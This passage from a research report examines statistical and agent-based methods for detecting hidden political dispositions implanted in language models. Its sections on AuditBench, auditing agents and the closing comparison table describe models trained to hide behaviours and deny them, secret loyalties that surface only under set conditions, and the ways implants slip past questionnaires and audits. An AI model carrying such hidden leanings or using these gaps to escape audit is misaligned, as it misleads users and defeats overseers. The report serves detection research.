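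Real differences can remain inside wider limits. *Mortality differences between ICUs that are regarded as 'in control'* makes this point about intensive care units whose death rates fall within the widened limits. An implant that moved a model's answers by 0.30 would also fall within the limits in the example, so a z of 1.9 is not evidence that the model has no implant.

### More runs, more items or a better panel

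More runs reduce only the sampling error. With 10,000 answers instead of 100, the z-score based on sampling error alone rises from 7.5 to 75, but the z-score that allows for ordinary variation rises only from 1.9 to 2.0.

Adding more items can help further if some of the ordinary variation is specific to individual items. Suppose ordinary models' deviations on the whole topic have a standard deviation of 0.10, and each item adds a stable deviation of its own with a standard deviation of 0.25. With five items, the combined standard deviation is √(0.10² + 0.25²/5) = 0.15, as in the example. The table shows how z changes with the numbers of items and runs. It keeps the sampling error at 0.04 for every 100 answers, which is slightly too high.

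| Items on the topic | Runs per item | Total answers | z for a gap of 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 100 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 2,000 | 10,000 | 2.0 |
| 20 | 5 | 100 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 2.7 |
| No limit | No limit | No limit | 3.0 |

For a total of 100 answers, 20 items with five runs each are much better than five items with 20 runs each. The evaluator still needs some repeats to measure how much the answers vary between runs. The limit of 3.0 comes from ordinary deviations on the whole topic, which extra questions on that topic can't average away.

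A better panel improves the estimates of the predicted rate and of the ordinary variation. A panel of 43 independent models leaves an 11% error, so the z of 1.9 could easily have been 1.8 or 2.2. A larger panel might also reveal patterns that make ordinary deviations predictable. If a second general dimension explained half their variance, the standard deviation would fall from 0.15 to 0.11 and z would rise to 2.6.

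Research on benchmark contamination, where test questions leak into a model's training data, offers some practical lessons. In *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026) count all repeated answers to one question as a single observation. They also estimated in advance how many questions would give an 80% chance of detecting contamination. In three tests, a standard formula based on the normal distribution gave between 8 and 42 questions, but the actual chances of detection with those numbers were 67%, 56% and 62%. Simulating the planned test itself worked better. When the simulation produced a number of questions, the chance of detection was between 79% and 92%.

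A political audit with five or ten items per topic is in the range where that formula failed, so planning it by simulation is safer. Shihab and colleagues also argue that a negative result means little unless the auditor reports how likely the test was to detect a problem.

### False alarms across many topics

Searching many topics produces false alarms even with a strict threshold. On a single topic, a clean model has a 0.135% chance of a z-score above 3. With 200 independent topics, its chance of exceeding 3 at least once is 1 − 0.99865²⁰⁰, or about 24%. Looking for deviations in both directions raises this to 42%. If an evaluator estimates the ordinary variation on each topic from only 43 models, error in that estimate raises the one-directional figure from 24% to about 36%.

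Most flagged models will then be clean if implants are rare. Suppose 1 model in 100 has an implant and the test catches 80% of them. Among 10,000 models:

| | Models | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| With an implant | 100 | 80 |
| Clean | 9,900 | about 2,340 |

Only about 3% of the flagged models have an implant. The 80% catch rate is also optimistic, because an implant must shift answers by about 3.84 standard errors to produce a z above 3 that often. With five items and 100 answers, that is a shift of 0.60, such as a drop in the liberal rate from 80% to 20%.

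Testing fewer topics reduces the problem. *Are Exam Questions Known in Advance?* describes a method that caught 80% of candidates with advance knowledge and wrongly flagged 3% of the others, on a test where 15 of the 28 questions had leaked. At the same rate of 1 guilty candidate in 100, about 21% of the candidates it flagged would be guilty. An evaluator who names one suspicious topic before testing benefits in the same way.

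The Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable false-alarm rate by the number of tests. To keep a clean model's chance of any false alarm at about 5% across 200 topics, the threshold must rise from 3 to 3.48. The test then catches 64% of the same implants instead of 80%, and about 12% of flagged models have an implant. A less strict approach controls the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of false alarms among the flagged results. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* does this separately for scored answers and for refusals, which also makes sense for political questions.

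Retesting a flagged topic on new items can do more, but the benefit depends on why ordinary models deviate. Suppose the evaluator writes the same number of new items and again requires a z above 3, without the Bonferroni correction. If all of the 0.15 comes from ordinary deviations on whole topics, clean models will often fail again, and only about 5% of the models that fail both tests will have an implant. If it is split as in the table of items and runs, with part coming from quirks of single items, the figure is about 40%. Rewording the old items would help less, because a quirk of the underlying question could survive the rewording.

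The evaluator must also choose the threshold and the topic without using the new items. Shihab and colleagues use separate data for developing their score, estimating its power and running the final test. Even a result that holds up on new data needs other evidence. Sinharay advises exam boards to combine person-fit statistics with sources such as seating charts, video and interviews. An evaluator might similarly use training records or the model's behaviour in other tasks.

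### Choosing what to compare the suspect with

When the suspect is compared with a panel, the residual contains all of the suspect's natural deviation. Comparing it with its earlier version instead removes whatever the two versions share. If the two versions' natural deviations on a topic have a correlation of r, the difference between these deviations has a standard deviation of 0.15 × √(2(1 − r)).

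With r at 0.8, the standard deviation is 0.095. If there are enough runs to make sampling error negligible, a shift of 0.30 has a z of 3.2, compared with 2.0 against the panel. With r at 0.3, the standard deviation is 0.18 and z falls to 1.7. The earlier version is a better reference than the panel only if r is above 0.5. To estimate r, the evaluator needs a collection of ordinary updates, because one pair of versions isn't enough to measure how much ordinary retraining changes results on a topic.

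Shihab and colleagues found that ordinary training can produce what looks like the effect an auditor is testing for. They trained a small model further on text that included benchmark answers without the questions, and the model then appeared to recognize the affected items. But an otherwise identical model that received the same amount of further training without those answers showed the same apparent effect. The answers had made no detectable difference, which testing the first model alone would not have revealed. A developer could run the same check by repeating an update without the suspicious data, but an outside evaluator usually can't.

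Matched control topics are a partial substitute. The evaluator chooses topics on which ordinary updates tend to move models about as much as on the suspicious topic, then subtracts the average change on those topics from the change on the suspicious one. If the liberal rate fell by 0.30 on gun control between versions and by an average of 0.10 on the control topics, a drop of 0.20 would remain.

In *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, Xiao and Cheng (2026) tested a similar design on models with known contamination. They compared each model's accuracy on original questions with its accuracy on paraphrases, then subtracted the same difference for a clean base model. They had first tried to compare models released before a benchmark with models released after it, but this failed because the older models were few and much weaker, and two ways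 of averaging the same estimates gave effects in opposite directions.

This design flagged 62% to 75% of the models trained on the original test questions, depending on the training method, and neither of two models trained only on legitimate data. The clean base model was essential because paraphrases can be harder than the original questions. On one benchmark, clean models scored about 21 points lower on the paraphrases for this reason. Control topics need the same adjustment, since even an unaltered model rarely gives liberal answers at the same rate on two political topics.

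| Comparison | What it removes | What can still mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Reference panel | Leanings that most models share on the topic | The suspect's natural deviation |
| Earlier version | Natural deviations that both versions share | Uneven effects of ordinary retraining, or an implant already present in the earlier version |
| Earlier version and control topics | Changes that also affect the control topics | An implant that spills over onto the control topics |

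Spillover into control topics closely resembles a problem in Xiao and Cheng's results. Some of their models had learned the paraphrases instead of the original questions, which contaminated the control, and the design flagged none of these models. A further comparison with newly written questions did reveal the contamination. An evaluator who suspects an implant about guns should likewise include some control topics far from guns. If policing were the only control, an implant that also changed answers about policing would partly cancel out in the comparison.

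Refusals need a separate comparison. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures* matches answers to the same item in two languages and counts how often a valid answer becomes a non-answer and how often the reverse happens. The same count works for two versions of a model. If 12 of 100 matched prompts changed from an answer to a refusal and two changed the other way, the standard test statistic would be (12 − 2)²/(12 + 2) = 7.1. A value at least this large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time if the prompts were independent.

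## How well the methods would find implanted dispositions

No published study appears to have run a bifactor or DIF analysis on language models with known political implants. Until someone does, the best guide is whether real implants behave as these methods need them to. An evaluator can flag an implant from a model's answers only if:

- the questionnaire has items on the implant's topic
- the disposition appears in response to ordinary prompts
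- it stays mostly on that topic
- it changes the opinions that the evaluator scores, and not just what the model leaves out or refuses to discuss
- the change is larger than the deviations of ordinary models

### Person fit on safety questions

The closest thing to a direct test is a study of safety rather than politics. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* fitted item response curves to 192 models' answers on eight safety benchmarks. The researchers then gave models a standing instruction to be as cautious as possible on HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests. The instruction covered every item in some runs, and in others only the category of harm where the model was normally weakest or only items containing a trigger phrase.

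The first test flagged any run whose person-fit score, l_z, was as low as those of the worst-fitting 10% of ordinary models. It caught 90% of the runs with caution in one category and 97% of those with a trigger phrase, but only 35% of those with general caution. General caution moves a model along the trait (by a median of 1.69 logits here) without making its answers inconsistent. A second test, which compared each model's estimated position with its earlier one, caught 84% of the runs with general caution. Together the two tests caught at least 94% of each kind of run, but using both also raises the chance of falsely flagging a clean model.

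The two kinds of caution correspond to a topic deviation and a general tilt, so the result is encouraging for finding strong, narrow implants. But the test was easier than a political one would be. The altered category was the one where the model normally refused least, so its refusals there were especially surprising. The test's 196 items also came from a single benchmark. Across all eight benchmarks, a single factor explained only 47% of the variance in models' abilities, so ordinary models would probably fit worse on a questionnaire with more varied topics.

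The 10% false-alarm rate was also high for a search. If 1 model in 100 had an implant, only about 8% of the flagged models would have one. The researchers add that prompted models may be easier to catch than models that vary their answers more adversarially.

### Topics that a questionnaire leaves out

A questionnaire could easily miss the topic of an implanted disposition. AuditBench, built by Sheshadri and colleagues, is a collection of 56 models with hidden behaviours. Most of its 14 behaviours, such as flattery, inventing citations and cheating on programming tests, are unrelated to political opinion. Only the preference for Russia's geopolitical interests and the scepticism about AI regulation are clearly political, and neither topic is among the eight issues that Aldahoul and colleagues scored in their voter survey. A model with either implant could answer every question on those issues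 exactly as its unaltered version would.

Adding topics improves coverage but also raises the chance of a false alarm, so the threshold has to rise. An evaluator would also need items on both the principle of AI regulation and particular laws, because the scepticism about AI regulation appears in discussions of specific legislation. A model might agree that governments should regulate AI, as an ordinary model would, and then find fault with every actual bill.

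### Behaviour on ordinary prompts

Sheshadri and colleagues trained their models to play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4, and gave them a standing instruction containing that name in every test. An evaluator who left out the instruction might see less of the implanted behaviour.

With the instruction, all 56 models showed their behaviour more often than the original Llama 3.3 70B did, in scenarios the researchers designed to bring it out. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) later applied a stricter standard to 13 AuditBench models built on a smaller model, Qwen3 14B. To pass, a model had to show its behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it. The lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the gap between its rate and that of the unaltered Qwen3 also had to be above 20 percentage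 points.

Only seven of the 13 models passed, including the one sceptical of AI regulation but not the one loyal to Russia. A model could fail because it rarely showed the behaviour or because the unaltered model behaved in much the same way.

This complicates any test of detection. If a questionnaire missed the loyalty to Russia in the Qwen3 version, there might have been little to find. Testing only the seven models that passed would show how well a method finds obvious implants, but not how well it finds subtle ones.

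An implant is much harder to detect when only some of a topic's items trigger it. In the earlier example, a topic has 100 answers and ordinary models' deviations have a standard deviation of 0.15. An implant that lowers the liberal rate from 80% to 20% has an absolute z-score of 3.9. If only half of the items trigger it, the rate falls to 50% and the absolute z-score is only 1.9.

*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) found that questioning rarely revealed a loyalty that appeared only under particular conditions, unless the auditors already knew whom the model favoured.

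### Narrow training with broad effects

An implanted disposition that spreads beyond its topic becomes partly a general tilt. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) studied 24 traits, such as cooperation and power-seeking, in three models. They strengthened one trait at a time through training or prompting, then measured all the others. The other traits typically shifted about a quarter as much as the intended one.

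These traits aren't political, but the figure gives an idea of how spread would affect a topic residual. If the implant also lowers the liberal rate on other topics, the prediction for its own topic falls too. The table continues the example above and assumes all items have the same curve.

| Spread to other topics | Liberal rate on other topics | Liberal rate on the implant's topic | Gap in points | z |
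|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 20% | 60 | 3.9 |
| About a quarter | 64% | 20% | 44 | 2.8 |
| Half | 50% | 20% | 30 | 1.9 |
| Complete | 20% | 20% | 0 | 0 |

A bifactor model would divide the change in the same way. The shift shared by all topics would go into the model's score on the general factor, and only the remainder into the specific factor. If a quarter of the implant's effect spreads to other topics, the implant drops below a threshold of 3, and the model also appears less liberal in general than it was. DIF analysis has the same problem because it treats the shift in most items as the general shift.

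The table assumes that the spread all goes in one political direction, but Hunter and colleagues measured its size regardless of direction. If an implant pushed some topics left and others right, the general tilt would hardly move and the gap would stay near 60 points. The other topics would gain deviations of up to 16 points, about as large as those assumed for ordinary models.

Training on political content seems mostly to shift models in a single direction. When Graham and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on slanted economics answers, its answers on most other topics shifted the same way. Fifty answers to workplace questions, written in the style of a human resources consultant and not openly political, moved the model left by about 90% as much as the left-leaning economics answers did. The size of the effect varies between models. The right-leaning economics answers moved GPT-4.1 by 0.19 on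 a scale from 0 to 1, but moved Gemma 3 12B by only 0.04.

Zhang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to lean right on one topic at a time and found that the lean spread substantially to other topics. Their measure of this spread, based on stance scores from -1 to 1, ranged from 0.50 after training on gender to 0.85 after training on crime. Freezing the general political neurons to contain the spread reduced it by nearly a third on average, with reductions ranging from 8% for science to 49% for crime. (The study gives a figure of about 20%, which matches the average absolute fall of 0.21 in the measure rather than the average percentage reduction.)

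Training on less political material can have a less orderly effect. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes two versions of Qwen2.5 32B, one trained to support "coastal" teams and the other "southern" ones. The hypothesis was that one would become more liberal and the other more conservative. On nine political questions with answers from 0 to 9, the two versions ended up similar to each other, with no clear lean. They also spread their probability more widely across the digits, whereas the original model had put at least 95% on one digit for all but one question. On a questionnaire, this would appear mainly as less stable answers.

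Graham and colleagues also found that examples in a prompt have narrower effects than training on similar examples. Five right-leaning economics answers in the prompt reproduced most of the shift that training caused on economics, but little of it on most other subjects. This is another reason to expect person fit to work less well on trained implants than it did on the prompted models in the HarmBench test.

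Spread can help the evaluator by exposing an implant on a topic the questionnaire leaves out. It may also be partly predictable. Hunter and colleagues found that training different models on the same examples produced similar patterns of spread, with a correlation of about 0.7. An evaluator with a particular implant in mind could train it into an open model, see which other topics move, and look for the same pattern in the suspect model.

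### Changes from harmless retraining

Retraining with no particular aim also changes a model. Hunter and colleagues trained copies of their three models on data designed to encourage no trait. In Qwen3.5 9B, traits shifted about half as much as they typically did when training targeted some other trait.

Whichever trait the researchers targeted in this model, the other traits tended to move back towards their levels in the base version. Across the 24 traits, the average shift correlated at 0.88 with the difference between the base and assistant versions. One interpretation is that almost any further training undoes some of the assistant training.

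Political leanings might behave the same way. Assistant versions usually lean further left than their base versions, so harmless retraining would tend to move a model right. GPT-4.1 moved right after Graham and colleagues trained it on deliberately balanced economics answers. They suggest that the answers still carried right-leaning implications, but a drift back towards the base model would explain the result equally well.

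An evaluator who compares a suspect model with its predecessor shouldn't treat a modest rightward shift on most topics as evidence of intent. A copy of the predecessor with the same amount of neutral retraining would be a better reference.

### Omissions and stray remarks

A questionnaire that scores only political direction can miss an implanted disposition even when its questions cover the right topic. A model might give the usual answer to "Should the state regulate AI companies?" but leave out the strongest arguments for regulation whenever it summarizes a debate. Similarly, the AuditBench models with the animal welfare behaviour withhold information from users who might harm animals, and someone who scored only the models' opinions on farming could overlook this.

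The evaluator could still measure omissions by listing the main facts and arguments on each topic in advance, asking the model for a summary, and recording which of them appear. Because a response either includes or omits each listed point, the same methods used for topic deviations apply. The evaluator would also need to count refusals separately.

Grok's off-topic remarks about South Africa in May 2025 would be hard for all of these methods to find. An agree-or-disagree format leaves no room for such remarks. If the evaluator collected free text and had a judge score its political direction, the judge might score the answer to the question and ignore the digression. Because the remarks were unrelated to the questions, they would also appear under every topic. A bifactor model groups items by the topic of the question, so it would have no specific factor for this behaviour.

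A simple count of how often South Africa came up in unrelated answers would have revealed the behaviour. But xAI attributed it to a change in the prompt, so an evaluator who tested the underlying model without that prompt would have found nothing. The test has to use the same configuration the public uses.

### Standing out from ordinary models

An implant can meet all the other conditions and still be too small to notice. The AuditBench check required a gap clearly above 20 percentage points between the altered model and its unaltered version. In the example with an ordinary standard deviation of 0.15, a gap of exactly 20 points has a z-score of only 1.3, so an implant that is obvious when compared with the unaltered version can still be unremarkable among other companies' models.

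Two studies of non-political answers confirm that sizeable differences arise without any implant. Kriegmair (2026), in *Machine individuality*, separated models' stable reactions to particular stimuli from general response styles, such as a habit of agreeing, and from noise. On average, the stable reactions accounted for 16.9% of the variance. In Dhar and colleagues' comparison of test languages, which used translations of the same items, the average shift in an item's difficulty was enough to change the chance of a correct answer by about 22 percentage points. Among the items that the DIF test flagged, the change was about 38 points.

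Comparison with other models is least useful when many of them share the deviation. Suppose ten models in a panel of 50 have the same shift of 2 standard deviations on a topic. This adds 4 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.64 to the covariance between any two items on the topic, compared with 0.078 in the earlier example with one altered model, so a specific factor would almost certainly appear.

The ten models would not look extreme on that factor, because their own deviation has widened the spread. If a fraction p of the panel shares a deviation and there is no other variation on the topic, each of those models lies √((1 − p)/p) standard deviations from the panel's average:

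| Models that share the deviation | Distance from the average, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 1 of 50 | 7 |
| 10 of 50 | 2 |
| 25 of 50 | 1 |

Ordinary variation would make all of these distances smaller. A possible example is DeepSeek's support for the Chinese government on issues where most other models take the opposite side. If models from several other Chinese developers share this leaning, a panel with many of them would have a specific factor for China, and DeepSeek's score on that factor might look normal. Comparing DeepSeek with its earlier models wouldn't help if they had the same leaning.

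An evaluator can deal with this by estimating the ordinary variation only from models outside the family, or by testing for DIF between the family and all other models. Both approaches require knowing which models belong to the same family.

Models can also inherit a hidden behaviour from one another. Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026), in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, trained new models to imitate AuditBench models' answers to everyday chat questions. The copies acquired knowledge of the hidden behaviours, even when the researchers removed every answer that openly showed them. The effect was much weaker when the copy started from a different base model. A reference panel is therefore safest when few of its models share a base model with the suspect model.

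### Auditing agents

An auditing agent is a language model that questions another model and decides what to ask next. Sheshadri and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5 as the agent. It investigated a model until it had written about 25,000 tokens (words or parts of words), then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess was right. The researchers did 16 runs for each combination of model and tools. The table shows some of the average success rates. In the three most successful set-ups, a helper model wrote a large, varied batch of inputs for the agent.

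| Tool, in addition to ordinary conversation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing plain text, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Continuing a reply that the helper has begun | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Adjusting the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

The agent's success depended at least as much on how the researchers had trained the models as on which tool it used. Averaged over all the tools, it succeeded 51.3% of the time with the easiest models, which had learned their behaviour from invented documents and had learned not to confess by imitating evasive replies. It succeeded 22.2% of the time with the hardest models, which had learned their behaviour from sample conversations and had learned not to confess through a method that also penalised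 confessions. With the hardest models, no tool improved on plain conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points.

These rates are not directly comparable with the detection rates of a statistical test, because the agent had ten guesses and every model it investigated had an implanted disposition. The experiment therefore does not measure how often the agent would report a disposition in a model that had none implanted.

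The case of AI regulation suggests how agents and questionnaires could work together. On one of the easier models, the agent found this behaviour in only one of 16 runs through conversation alone, but in eight with a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into interpretable features. The tool had shown features related to AI governance, which prompted the agent to ask about AI policy. A questionnaire with items on AI laws might provide the same hint with little effort, while an agent can ask follow-up questions and find behaviours that no item covers.

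Hints can also make the agent less accurate. It identified the animal welfare behaviour in 37 of 64 runs with the Petri transcripts and 60 without them, because it relied on the transcripts instead of exploring for itself. An agent given a list of flagged topics, most of them false alarms, could make the same mistake.

### Methods that need the model's weights

Developers and some outside auditors can access a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so they can compare its internal activity before and after an update. Sheshadri and colleagues cite an experiment by Minder and colleagues in which an agent used this comparison to infer the subject of narrow training significantly better than it could from prompting alone. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that narrow training changes a small, easily interpreted part of a model, so behaviours that develop more diffusely may be harder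 to find.

Kane and colleagues test for a suspected behaviour by training a small part of the model, usually 3% to 25% of its adjustable parameters, on examples of that behaviour. A model that already has the behaviour tends to learn it more fully than one that doesn't. The test distinguished all seven AuditBench models that had passed their check from the unaltered Qwen3, even though the training examples were only related to the hidden behaviours, not identical to them. For the model sceptical of AI regulation, for instance, the examples dismissed safety reviews and called for rapid deployment.

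The approach requires a guess about the behaviour, and a questionnaire could supply one. Its error rates are unknown, as Kane and colleagues acknowledge.

Prasanna and colleagues found that copies inherited hidden behaviours from the original models but disclosed them more readily, which helps an auditor. When asked directly about hidden goals, the originals disclosed them 22% of the time on average. The copies did so 65% of the time, measured at the stage of training when each copy's disclosure rate was highest. These figures are for document-trained originals that had learned to imitate evasive replies, and the gains were much smaller for those that had also learned from penalties. A model trained on sample conversations may be unable to describe its own behaviour at all. Asking it about hidden goals would then be a poor test, but a questionnaire could still work because it does not depend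 on the model's knowledge of itself.

### An experiment to test the methods

AuditBench would allow an inexpensive first test. Four of its 56 Llama models are sceptical of AI regulation and four favour Russia. The other 48 started from the same model and had similar training for unrelated behaviours, so they would show how much such training changes political answers by accident. Researchers could give all 56 a questionnaire on eight topics, including AI laws and Russia, with about 20 items per topic. They should leave out farming because some of the 48 were trained on animal welfare, which could affect their answers. The item writers should not know which behaviours the models have.

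Such a test could reveal a serious failure but could not establish that a method is reliable. Even if it flagged all eight political models, its true detection rate could be as low as 69%. If it flagged none of the other 48, its true false-alarm rate could still be 6%. (Both are 95% limits and assume independent models.)

A full experiment would need more models and more kinds of implant. To measure a detection rate of 80% to within ten percentage points, researchers would need about 60 models with implants. To show that the false-alarm rate is below 1%, they would need about 300 clean models and no false alarms. Models built from the same base model provide less evidence than independent ones, so the experiment should use as many base models as possible.

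The implants should vary in topic, direction, strength and training method, and some should concern topics that the questionnaire omits. The clean models should include ordinary releases and copies with neutral retraining. A third group of models should have a general tilt but no implant, to show whether the methods mistake the tilt for a topic deviation. Before anyone runs the questionnaire, a separate team should measure how strongly each implant appears in free conversation and how far it has spread. Weak implants should stay in the experiment, with their results reported separately.

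The researchers should fix the thresholds on one set of models and test them on another. They should also include a simple method for comparison, which subtracts a model's overall average from its average on each topic and compares the result with the same figure for other models. Bifactor and DIF analyses require more data and more assumptions, so an evaluator has little reason to use them if they don't find more implants at the same false-alarm rate.

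The table below shows what to expect. Nobody has tested the methods directly, so the two middle columns are based on the arithmetic and the most similar experiments.

| Type of implant | Comparison with a panel (bifactor scores or topic residuals) | DIF against an earlier version | Auditing agents and methods that use the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong opinion on a topic in the questionnaire | Likely to find it | Likely to find it | Agents often find it if they ask about the topic |
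| Weak opinion on a topic in the questionnaire | Likely to miss it | May find it if ordinary updates change little | Uncertain |
| Opinion on a topic the questionnaire omits | Only through spread | Only through spread | Agents may find it by exploring |
| Opinion that spreads to most topics | Appears mainly as a general tilt | Appears mainly as a general shift | May find it, but with less to mark one topic out |
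| Omissions, refusals or stray remarks | Only if scored separately | Only if scored separately | Agents may notice them in free conversation |
| Disposition that appears only under particular conditions | Likely to miss it | Likely to miss it | Questioning rarely finds it; limited retraining has worked in small tests |
| Deviation shared by a whole family of models | Forms a specific factor on which each model may look ordinary | Misses it if the earlier version has it too | Comparing internals requires a version without it |
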